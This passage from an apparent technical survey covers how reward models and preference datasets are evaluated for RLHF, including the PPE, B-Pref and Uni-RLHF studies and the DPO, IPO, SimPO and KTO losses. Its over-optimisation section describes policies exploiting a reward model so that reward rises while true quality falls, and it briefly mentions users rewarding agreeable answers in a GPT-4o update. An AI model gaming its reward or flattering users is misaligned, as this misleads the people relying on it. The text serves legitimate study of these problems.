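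Frick and colleagues checked PPE against human opinion. They had nine reward models each score 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts, and used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one in a preference pair. They then trained one policy with DPO on each reward model's pairs and put all nine policies on Chatbot Arena, where 12,190 votes compared them with each other and with three untrained baselines. The best policy was rated 1216 and the worst 1172, so the best would win about 56% of direct comparisons with the worst. The original model was rated 1178, and four of the nine reward models produced no measurable improvement over it.

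Accuracy on PPE's human votes predicted these ratings best. The correlation was 0.77 for overall accuracy and reached 0.80 when the team gave most weight to each reward model's weakest categories. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings. With only nine policies, though, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95. The benchmark votes and the final votes also came from the same website, so both reflect its visitors' tastes. When the researchers adjusted the final ratings for style, the correlation with the human votes fell slightly.

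*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also reports that accuracy is more closely related to results under best-of-N than under PPO, and that reward models with similar accuracy can produce quite different policies.

### An accurate reward model that barely distinguishes

Razin and colleagues offer one explanation for the weaker link with PPO. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses the gaps between them. In the earlier example of leave-one-out REINFORCE, rewards of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5 gave the first response an advantage of 1.33. Scores of 1.02, 1.01, 1.005 and 1.005 have the same order and accuracy, but the advantage is only 0.0133, so the push towards the best response is a hundred times weaker.

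The relevant quantity is the reward variance, which measures how widely the scores spread over the responses that the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

Reducing the variance to a thousandth therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. A second proof shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while training with a very inaccurate one is fast. This proof assumes each response has its own adjustable probability, which is much simpler than a real language model.

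Their experiments used a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and treated a strong public reward model as the true reward. One of the reward models tested was artificial. It kept the true reward's ranking but squeezed the scores together. It was 100% accurate, yet it improved the policy much more slowly than reward models with 59% to 66% accuracy on the policy's responses. The researchers had put every reward model on the same scale, so the artificial model's low variance meant that it separated likely responses poorly. After one pass over the prompts, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in true reward, and the average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, including the artificial one.

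In a second experiment with public reward models, training with the highest-variance model increased that model's scores the most but didn't produce the best policies, because the model was too inaccurate. The best reward model also differed between policies, so a dataset test should include the variance of scores across several responses from the intended policy. The reward model trained only on the policy's own pairs had twice the variance of the one trained only on UltraFeedback.

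Other researchers have tried to improve the accuracy score itself. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives more weight to the ranking mistakes that do the most harm during training. The weighted score usually predicts policy results better, though sometimes still weakly. For generative reward models, *R-Align* (2026) also checks whether the model's written reasons are sound, and reports a correlation of 0.95 with policy results on HelpSteer3, where accuracy alone predicted little.

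### Over-optimisation

Every test so far measures how good a reward model is at one moment, but the policy keeps changing in response to the model's scores. At first, the reward and the true quality of the responses rise together. Later, the policy starts producing responses that the reward model overrates, and quality can fall while the reward continues to rise, which is called over-optimisation.

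Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by replacing people with a large "gold" reward model. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, smaller reward models learned from 90,000 of them, and policies trained against the smaller ones. The researchers could then look up the gold score at any point. For best-of-N, it followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}, \qquad \text{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

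where KL is the drift from the starting model, $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ how fast over-optimisation sets in. Take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$ as an illustration. The gold score is 0.80 at best-of-16, peaks at 0.83 near best-of-43, and falls to 0.66 by best-of-1,000. A team that tested only best-of-16 would see no sign of the decline. The researchers had fitted their formula on N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve but needed far more drift to reach its peak.

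More data delayed the decline and raised the gold score, but below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly beat guessing. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons didn't help. There was weak evidence that reward models with the same held-out loss withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size. This supports using held-out tests, but only where the labels come from the true reward, as they did here.

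Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the drift the developer allows. Drift beyond roughly $\log M$ brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons would raise the ceiling by only about 12%. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. It doesn't account for systematic bias in the comparisons.

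*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tracked creative-writing policies as they trained with online DPO. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories than judges that answered immediately, but the immediate judges trained better policies in seven of eight matched settings. With 4-billion-parameter models, the policy trained by the reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 from the gold evaluator and fell to 501 by the end, while the policy trained by the immediate judge peaked at 961. The gold evaluator was itself an immediate judge with the same kind of training, so it may have favoured policies trained by similar judges. A small follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive.

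Developers can look for over-optimisation before training a policy by having the reward model choose from increasingly large sets of responses to problems with known answers. Frick and colleagues did this with up to 32 responses per prompt. On the coding problems, many reward models chose worse responses as the sets grew, because a larger set was more likely to contain a wrong program that the reward model overrated.

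## Testing datasets on control tasks where the true reward is known

The designers of a simulated robot task write its true reward function, which nobody can do for a chatbot's answers. For a one-legged hopping robot, the function rewards moving forward and penalizes energy use. Researchers can hide this function from the policy, train the policy on comparisons of short clips, and then use the function to score what the policy does.

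Researchers can compare a policy trained on people's labels with policies trained on the true reward and on scripted labels, which a program computes from that reward. The drop from true reward to scripted labels shows how much performance is lost by learning from comparisons at all, and the drop from scripted labels to people's labels shows how much is lost through human judgement. Games and simulated driving allow the same test.

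### Labellers with one fault each

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a program that compares clips using the true reward and can imitate particular human faults. Two of the tasks were walking, each with a different simulated robot, and the other two were jobs for a robot arm.

| Simulated labeller | How it compares two clips |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward |
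| Stochastic | Picks at random, using Bradley-Terry probabilities |
| Mistake | Follows the oracle but flips 10% of labels |
| Skip | Gives no label when both clips are poor |
| Equal | Marks a tie when the totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |

The myopic labeller multiplies each step's reward by 0.9 for every step that follows it, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the total weight.

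The team trained policies with PrefPPO, which is PPO with a reward model learned from the labels, and with PEBBLE, which also reuses old experience and rescores it whenever the reward model changes. PEBBLE did better on most tasks. Both methods performed fairly well when the labeller skipped pairs or marked ties, and on the four-legged robot these labels were even more useful than the oracle's. Performance often fell badly with the mistake and stochastic labellers. Softening the labels, so that the chosen clip counted as 95% likely to be better instead of 100%, barely helped in the one task where the team tried it.

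These results support letting labellers skip a pair or report a tie instead of guessing. However, each simulated labeller has only one fault, and all of them judge by the same reward used to score the policy, whereas real people may judge by different criteria.

### Two thousand comparisons per task

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, collected labels from people on a much larger scale. Their labelling platform supports five kinds of feedback:

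- comparing two clips
- comparing them separately on several attributes, such as speed and stride length
- rating one clip as good, average or bad
- marking important objects in an image
- marking the key moments in a clip

About 100 paid workers aged 18 to 45 did the labelling. None had experience in robotics or reinforcement learning. They produced 30 datasets covering more than 15 million steps of behaviour. Most datasets have 2,000 comparisons. The clips last four seconds for the walking robots and two seconds for the games.

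Each task came with written rules and five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. The researchers also mixed in some pairs with expert labels, discarded work that fell below an accuracy threshold, and rewrote the instructions when they saw recurring problems. To test these steps, they had five workers work under three conditions, labelling clips of a car turning left at a junction. Adding the examples raised agreement with the experts, and adding the filters raised it again, to 98%. That figure comes from one driving task with explicit rules, such as preferring the car that reaches its destination, so it is weak evidence of the accuracy of the other 29 datasets.

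The labelling rules for the walking robots also differ from the true reward. Workers had to prefer a robot that was walking normally to one that was about to fall, even if the second had travelled further. The true reward for the same four seconds could be higher for the second robot. A worker can therefore follow the instructions and still give a label that disagrees with the true reward used to evaluate the policy.

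### Three ways to learn from recordings

In these tests, the reward model first scores every step in D4RL, a public collection of recorded behaviour. The policies then learn offline from the scored data, without acting in the environment.

The main danger is overestimating actions that the recordings don't contain. Suppose the hopping robot's recordings include weak and medium pushes but no hard ones. A network that estimates long-term reward might give 80 for the medium push and 120 for a hard push. In online training, the robot would try the hard push and fall over, and the resulting low reward would bring the estimate down. In offline training, the robot can't try the push, so each algorithm needs some protection against overestimates.

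Implicit Q-learning (IQL) estimates values only for actions recorded in the dataset. It then trains the policy to imitate those actions, giving more weight to the ones that did better than usual.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) does evaluate the hard push but lowers its estimated value, perhaps from 120 to 60. By design, it lowers estimates for actions that the recordings don't support and holds up estimates for actions they do support.

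TD3BC adds imitation to TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. It trains the policy to choose actions with a high estimated value but penalizes it for differing from the recorded action. This resembles the drift penalty in RLHF, which keeps the policy close to the starting model rather than to recorded actions.

### From 1.8 to 87.1 with the same labels

Yuan and colleagues trained two kinds of reward model on each set of labels. One is a simple network that scores each step on its own. The other is a transformer that also uses earlier steps and learns which moments in a clip matter most. The table gives average scores on nine locomotion datasets, where 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 that of an expert.

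| Algorithm | True reward | Scripted, simple network | Crowd, simple network | Scripted, transformer | Crowd, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| CQL | 78.3 | 50.9 | 50.1 | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| TD3BC | 76.5 | 74.8 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 71.8 |

With the simple network, switching from scripted labels, which are computed from the true reward, to crowd labels lowers the score by less than one point under IQL or CQL but by 22.9 points under TD3BC. With the transformer, crowd labels lead to a score 8.5 points higher than scripted ones under TD3BC. A team that tested only with TD3BC would therefore have rejected the crowd labels if it used the simple network, but preferred them if it used the transformer.

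Scores on single datasets vary even more. On the hopping robot's "medium-replay" dataset, which contains recordings from throughout its early training, the same crowd labels with the simple network gave 87.1 under IQL, 25.8 under TD3BC and 1.8 under CQL. The transformer reversed the order, with 22.7 under IQL, 41.4 under TD3BC and 53.0 under CQL. The crowd workers can't have caused the simple network's low score under CQL, because scripted labels scored only 2.1 there.

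The hopper medium-replay dataset also explains the near-tie under IQL with the simple network. Crowd labels did better by 17 points on that dataset, but scripted labels did better on seven of the nine datasets, mostly by a few points. Without hopper medium-replay, the averages would be 74.2 for scripted labels and 71.6 for crowd labels.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that IQL is the most consistent of the three algorithms, and the table supports this. They also describe the transformer as more stable and better on average with crowd labels, but on these tasks that is true only for CQL and TD3BC, not for IQL. Finally, they conclude that crowd labels are competitive with scripted ones in most environments, which holds except for TD3BC with the simple network.

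Each score averages only three training runs, and some of those runs differed widely, as with one TD3BC score for crowd labels of 74.5 with a standard deviation of 59.1. The true-reward column for TD3BC also seems to contain copying errors. Its three scores for the two-legged walker match IQL's to the second decimal place, including the standard deviations, and its hopper medium-replay score is identical to one of IQL's scores with scripted labels. The comparison between scripted and crowd labels doesn't use that column.

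An algorithm can score higher with a learned reward than with the true reward, even when the true-reward score is correct. On nine datasets for a robot hand that twirls a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail, CQL averaged 2.1 with the true reward, 42.4 with scripted labels and 40.2 with crowd labels (both with the simple network). Scripted labels add no information to the true reward, so the learned reward was probably easier for CQL to use because it gives every step some score, while the true reward in these tasks is sparse.

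### Five games and three driving tasks

Workers had to play each Atari game for at least ten minutes before labelling. The team used only one algorithm on these games, a version of CQL that handles a fixed set of moves.

| Game | True reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78.2 | 62.4 ± 7.8 | 64.5 ± 10.6 |
| Breakout | 79.9 | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 33.5 ± 10.8 |
| Enduro | 196.9 | 189.5 ± 8.3 | 191.5 ± 8.3 |
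| Pong | 14.5 | 18.5 ± 2.2 | 18.6 ± 2.1 |
| Q*bert | 11,013 | 8,171 ± 2,388 | 11,302 ± 313 |

Yuan and colleagues report that crowd labels consistently beat scripted ones and came close to the true reward. Crowd labels have the higher average in every game, but in Boxing, Enduro and Pong the difference is smaller than one standard deviation. The advantage is clear only in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and even there crowd labels reached less than half of the true-reward score. This advantage may be because a script counts only the points scored within two seconds, while a person can see whether the paddle is about to miss the ball.

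The researchers wrote the reward for the driving tasks by hand. It has eight parts, including 20 points for arriving, minus 40 for a collision and minus 1 for changing lanes. They scored the policies on how often the car arrived successfully, so the evaluation also tested the hand-written reward.

| Task, trained with IQL | Hand-written reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising on a straight road | 71% | 55% | 62% |
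| Turning left at a junction | 53% | 52% | 70% |
| Avoiding cars that cut in | 85% | 81% | 80% |
| Average | 70% | 63% | 71% |

Policies trained on crowd labels match those trained on the hand-written reward on average, but only because they do better on the left turn. They do worse on the other two tasks. The left turn is also the task where the team measured 98% agreement between crowd labels and experts. In one recorded example, the policy trained on the hand-written reward ran into the car ahead, while the one trained on crowd labels stopped and waited. The team tested only IQL, so these results can't show whether the driving labels would also work with TD3BC.

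### Feedback other than comparisons

Yuan and colleagues tested attribute and key-moment feedback on a smaller scale. With 4,000 attribute comparisons for a two-legged walker, they trained a single policy that could change its speed or posture on request. One attribute was how human the walk looked, which no formula measures. Five people watched three videos made with different settings for it. All five correctly picked the most human-like, and four correctly picked the least. For two mazes, workers marked key moments such as turns, and a network learned to predict the next one as a subgoal for the policy. TD3BC's score rose from 59.5 to 131.7 in the medium maze and from 97.1 to 150.6 in the large one, again with wide variation between runs.

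Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six kinds of simulated feedback on ten tasks: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, scores for groups of similar situations, and comparisons between such groups. The two kinds based on groups generally gave the best policies. Scores for groups also remained effective when noise was added, but the researchers concede that such feedback would be hard to collect from people. Combining all six reward models matched the best single kind on a task with a running robot but gave average or worse results on one with a walking robot.

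They also checked how closely each learned reward followed the true one, and found that this didn't reliably predict how well the policy performed. For a simulated ant, the learned rewards correlated strongly with the true reward, yet policies trained on them performed much worse than policies trained on the true reward. For a humanoid robot, some policies came close to expert level although the correlation was low. Moderate label noise sometimes improved the policy while making the reward model less accurate. The noise mostly flipped labels on pairs with similar rewards, so the team suspects that it made the reward model rely on clearer differences. The mistake labeller in *B-Pref* flips labels on obvious pairs as often as on close ones, which may be why its errors did more harm.

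### Good policies from wrong rewards

A high score can show that the labels were good only if the policy would have scored worse without them. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) replaced every reward in D4RL datasets with zero or with the dataset's average reward. They then trained policies with advantage-weighted regression, which imitates recorded actions in much the same way as IQL.

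| Recordings | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot, medium skill | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 |
| Running robot, medium skill | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 |
| Running robot, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 |
| Small maze | 104 | 57 | 55 |
| Medium maze | 135 | 31 | 35 |

If every reward is the same, no action looks better than another, so the algorithm copies the recordings. That is enough when the recordings show the robot doing the task correctly. The maze recordings show trips to many different places, so the policy needs a reward to learn where to go.

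Shin and colleagues calculated how far the score dropped when the true reward was replaced with the best-scoring uninformative one, and kept only the five tasks where it dropped by about 20% or more. They also tested six of the nine locomotion datasets that Uni-RLHF later used, where the drops ranged from 0% to 11.4%. *Uni-RLHF* cites this work but includes no run with a constant or random reward.

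Some policies trained on wrong rewards beat the recordings, so copying can't be the whole explanation. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 policies, many of them on zero rewards, random rewards or the true reward with its sign reversed. They attribute the effect to the way the algorithms avoid anything outside the recordings. When the hopping robot falls, its recording stops, so long recordings are those in which it stayed upright and kept moving. A policy that learns only to stay in situations covered by the recordings therefore learns to hop, even if the reward is unrelated to hopping.

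Li and colleagues found IQL more tolerant of wrong rewards than CQL, which failed almost completely with them on the two-legged walker. They didn't test TD3BC. Because IQL can manage with a wrong reward, the near-tie between crowd and scripted labels under IQL is weak evidence that the labels are right.

How much the true reward matters also depends on the recordings. It mattered more for the medium-replay recordings of the hopper and the walker, which show many different ways of staying upright. It also mattered for the running robot's "medium-expert" recordings, which mix good and mediocre runs of equal length. On these, *Uni-RLHF* found that crowd labels with the simple network scored 1.2 points below scripted ones under IQL, 6.3 below under CQL and 20.3 below under TD3BC. With the transformer, the two kinds of label were within two points of each other under all three algorithms. So even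 where the true reward matters, the gap between crowd and scripted labels can depend on the algorithm.

A random-reward baseline makes the other scores easier to interpret. Each algorithm in the comparison needs its own baseline, made by retraining it on the same recordings with a random reward at each step. Suppose the true reward gives a score of 80 and crowd labels give 73, or 91% as much. If random rewards give 70, the labels account for only 3 of the 10 points that the true reward adds. If random rewards give 20, the labels account for 53 of 60. Li and colleagues recommend also training with zero and reversed rewards, and using the lowest of the three scores to measure how well the policy can do from the recordings alone.

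### Newer test sets

Some researchers have since moved to other recordings. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced new datasets because policies trained on wrong rewards can solve D4RL tasks. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reused that paper's recordings of robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) mainly uses the DeepMind Control Suite, with recordings from policies that explored without any reward. But changing the benchmark doesn't by itself solve the problem. Li and colleagues also got good policies from wrong rewards on Meta-World tasks, using recordings they had made by running a competent program with added noise.

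Recent papers still use the older data. *Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests its method on Uni-RLHF's crowd and scripted labels with the same three algorithms. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes D4RL locomotion, with human labels for one hopper dataset and scripted labels for everything else.

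Recent tests with human labellers are small. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers labelled 400 pairs of clips of a robot arm opening a window. The volunteers could see each clip's total reward, so their labels were probably closer to scripted labels than unaided human labels would be.

In 2026, Zhou and Biyik trained policies on 12 D4RL tasks using reward models that differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences, but the policies performed about equally well. Zhou and Biyik point to earlier studies in which better reward models didn't reliably give better policies. Some of the tasks may also be learnable with almost no information from the reward, and training on random rewards would show which ones.

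## Testing a dataset by training language models with suitable algorithms

The most direct test of a language dataset is to train a model on it and check whether its answers improve. The test is only fair if the training algorithm can use the kind of label in the dataset. DPO, for example, can't learn from a thumbs-up on a single answer, because it needs two answers to the same prompt.

| Labels | Suitable training | Reason |
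|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs, with responses like the policy's own | DPO, IPO or SimPO | These methods are cheap, but learn only from the responses in the dataset |
| Preference pairs, with enough computing power to generate new responses | Reward model, then PPO or REINFORCE | The reward model can score responses and prompts that nobody has labelled |
| Single thumbs-up or thumbs-down marks | KTO | It treats each response separately |
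| Numerical ratings | Regression reward model, then PPO or REINFORCE | It learns how good a response is, not just which of two is better |
| Choices that arrive during training | Online training | The labels cover the responses that the policy writes now |

Several methods can use preference pairs. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes PPO as flexible but unstable and DPO as simple but prone to overfitting. IPO and SimPO each change DPO's loss to fix a particular weakness.

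### IPO and pairs that look unanimous

Most datasets have one label per pair. If 80% of people prefer the Ramaphosa answer and the developer asks only one person, the data will probably show a 100% preference for it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that implies an infinite score gap. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that DPO then keeps widening the gap however large $\beta$ is. A separate reward model is less affected, because in practice it never fits such labels perfectly.

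IPO gives the gap a finite target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

In IPO, $\tau$ sets the strength of regularisation, as $\beta$ does in DPO. When $\tau$ is 0.1, the target for the gap is 5, and the loss rises again if the gap grows beyond that. Suppose the starting model gives two responses equal probability and everyone prefers the first. DPO's best policy always gives the first response, whatever the value of $\beta$. IPO's best policy gives it 62% of the time when $\tau$ is 1 and 99% of the time when $\tau$ is 0.1.

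IPO doesn't assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, but it sets the same target whether the preferred response is slightly or much better. The target falls only when labels on the same pair conflict, for example from 5 to 3 if one labeller in five disagrees.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four possible responses. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that a model trained with IPO can drift arbitrarily far from the starting model when the pairs cover only some responses. The loss constrains the probabilities of the two labelled responses only relative to each other, so both can lose nearly all their probability to a third, unlabelled response.

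### SimPO and the length of a response

DPO rewards a change in probability, which doesn't guarantee that the chosen response ends up likelier than the rejected one. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found that after DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO trains on that average directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

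The number of tokens in a response is $|y|$, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen response should score above the rejected one. Suppose the chosen response has an average log-probability of −0.8 per token and the rejected one −1.0, with $\beta$ at 2 and $\gamma$ at 1. The chosen response scores higher, but the bracket is −0.6 and the loss is 1.04. Without the margin, the loss would be 0.51.

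Dividing by length matters because every extra token lowers a response's total log-probability. When Meng and colleagues removed the division, the model wrote longer and worse answers.

SimPO has no reference model, so nothing in the loss keeps the policy close to its starting point. Meng and colleagues rely instead on a low learning rate, varied prompts and the model's resistance to forgetting. Training with SimPO is therefore riskier on a dataset confined to one subject than on a broad one.

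*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) criticises the margin because training keeps pushing strongly until the chosen response leads by $\gamma/\beta$ per token, even if that response is factually wrong. DPO doesn't account for factual accuracy either, so both methods depend on accurate labels.

### KTO and single marks

KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimization, after two psychologists who studied how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, apply the idea to single responses. With $r$ as the log of how much likelier training has made a response, the losses are

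$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{good}} = \lambda_D\big[1-\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{bad}} = \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-r))\big]$$

The reference point $z_0$ estimates how far the policy has drifted overall. A good response has to gain more than this, so the policy can't lower the loss just by drifting.

The weights $\lambda_D$ for good responses and $\lambda_U$ for bad ones correct for unequal numbers of each. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good responses 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. With 1,000 thumbs-up and 10,000 thumbs-down, $\lambda_D$ should be between 10 and 15 if $\lambda_U$ is 1. For toxicity prevention, where avoiding bad responses matters more, they suggest giving the bad responses more total weight than the good ones.

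On Llama 7B, KTO still beat DPO after 90% of the good responses were discarded. Another test used only one response per prompt from OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations, which cut the data by 72%. Mistral 7B trained with KTO on this smaller set won 63.1% of comparisons, against 60.0% when trained with DPO on the full pairs. The margins of error are almost four points, so that result is closer to a tie than a win for KTO.

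A developer can split preference pairs into individually labelled responses, marking every chosen response as good and every rejected one as bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this assumption naive. If both answers are wrong, the less wrong one is still labelled good. Real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can also mislead, since users may reward agreeable answers, as OpenAI suspected after its GPT-4o update.

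KTO also differs from DPO in how it handles labels that the policy strongly contradicts. If the value inside $\sigma$ is −4, DPO updates the model at 98% of its maximum strength and KTO at about 7% of its own. This limits the effect of mistaken labels on KTO, but it can also prevent KTO from learning from correct labels on hard examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore recommend DPO for clean, consistent preferences and KTO for noisy or contradictory ones. They base this on theory and on how well KTO did with public datasets, not on an experiment that varied the noise.

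No loss performs best on every test. Ethayarajh and colleagues and Meng and colleagues trained similar Mistral models on UltraFeedback, but their tests ranked KTO and DPO differently. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO scored 53.5% on school mathematics problems and DPO 40.0%. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO won 21.5% of length-controlled comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, DPO 15.1%, KTO 13.1% and IPO 11.8%. On delta-learning pairs, Geng and colleagues found that SimPO improved the average of 11 benchmarks by 5.2 points, about one point less than DPO.

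### The same responses with ratings and preferences

To compare two kinds of label fairly, researchers need both kinds for the same responses. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released such a dataset in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Three to five people rated both responses in each pair from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and four other qualities, then said which was better on the six-point scale that HelpSteer3 later used. After filtering, 7,118 pairs remained.

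The preferences correlated strongly (0.90) with the differences in helpfulness ratings. But about 27% of pairs had equal ratings, and in nearly half of those pairs the labellers still showed a consistent preference, which could not be inferred from the ratings alone.

Each kind of label was then used to train a different kind of reward model. A regression reward model learns to predict the rating $s$ by minimising $(r(x,y)-s)^2$. This assumes that a rating of 4 means the same thing for every prompt and labeller. Each of the model's scores is meaningful on its own, so a developer can discard every response that scores below 3. Bradley-Terry scores only allow comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

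| Reward model | Labels | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | Preferences without strength | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry weighted by strength | Preferences with strength | 92.7 |
| Regression, then weighted Bradley-Terry | Ratings, then preferences | 93.7 |
| Regression, then weighted Bradley-Terry | Ratings, then pairs made from ratings | 92.9 |

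Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little if the loss uses all the information in the labels. The near-tie between 93.0 and 92.7 supports this. The last two rows suggest that real preferences add something that ratings lack. However, the team used RewardBench scores to choose the learning rates and the final version of each model, so differences of less than a point are weak evidence.

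They next trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as the policy. An AI judge scored it on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. Only the AlpacaEval 2 scores were corrected for response length. The response lengths come from a third benchmark, MT-Bench.

| Policy training | Source of the signal | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 |
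| DPO | Pairs made from ratings | 32.6 | 47.7 | 1,609 |
| DPO | Preferences | 40.4 | 52.8 | 1,502 |
| PPO | Best combined reward model | 43.8 | 58.6 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE | Best combined reward model | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |

DPO did better with real preferences than with pairs made from ratings, which supports collecting labels in the format that training will use. The experiment doesn't show whether ratings or preferences give a better policy through a reward model, because PPO and REINFORCE both used a reward model trained on both kinds of label. The team also ran PPO with an older reward model trained only on ratings. This run did worse, but that reward model was built on Llama 3 instead of Llama 3.1, so the labels may not be the reason.

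Training on the dataset with DPO lowered the Arena-Hard score, while REINFORCE raised it by 29 points, so a team that tested only with DPO would have thought the dataset nearly useless. The REINFORCE model's answers were 27% longer than the starting model's, which may have helped on Arena-Hard, but the length-corrected score also rose by almost 20 points.

### What mattered most in 2024

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much each part of preference training contributes. They started from Tülu 2 13B, which averaged 56.8 across their benchmark categories, and changed one part at a time.

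| Change | Effect on the average score |
|---|---|
| Choice among 14 datasets, using DPO | Scores from 51.5 to 61.0 |
| PPO instead of DPO, on five datasets | +0.1 to +1.2 |
| 70B reward model instead of 13B | +0.2 to +0.6 |
| More mathematics and coding prompts during PPO | −0.3 to −0.7 |

They ranked the dataset first in importance, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. The range of scores across datasets is partly due to two sets of Chatbot Arena votes, which made the model much less safe. Without those two sets, the scores run from 56.2 to 61.0. The datasets also varied in size, from about 7,000 to 500,000 pairs.

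To compare algorithms, the researchers cut four of the five datasets to 60,908 pairs; the fifth, Arena, was smaller. The datasets ranked in the same overall order with DPO and PPO. But on reasoning, Nectar, a synthetic dataset, came last with DPO and second with PPO. An average score can therefore hide a change in rank that matters to a team building a mathematics assistant.

Prompts also mattered more for improving a single skill. PPO raised accuracy on a school mathematics benchmark from 46% to 62% with a 70B reward model and prompts from the benchmark's training set.

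Later work revised some of these findings. Melikidze and colleagues found that switching from DPO to SimPO could matter more than most choices of dataset, and Malik and colleagues showed that a reward model has to match the policy. In HelpSteer2-Preference, REINFORCE beat PPO by a much larger margin than PPO had beaten DPO in Ivison and colleagues' tests. Developers now often use verifiable rewards for mathematics, where a larger reward model had helped most. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still says that carefully tuned PPO can match or beat DPO on difficult tasks, but it cites studies from 2024.

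### Five datasets and UltraMix

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares five open datasets using DPO with fixed settings. Of these, TuluDPO is the Tülu 3 preference data, ORPO is a general mixture named after a training method, and Code-Preference-Pairs contains only programming tasks. The scores are averages over 14 benchmarks.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
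|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| UltraMix | 56.0 | 62.1 |

TuluDPO was the best of the five original datasets on these models and on six others. The order of the lower-ranked datasets depended on the starting model. ORPO beat UltraFeedback on three of the eight models and lost on five, and it left SmolLM3 3B worse than before training. The coding data raised Llama's score on one programming test from 57.9 to 70.7 but lowered its score on a science reasoning test from 55.0 to 45.1, which can't be seen from the average.

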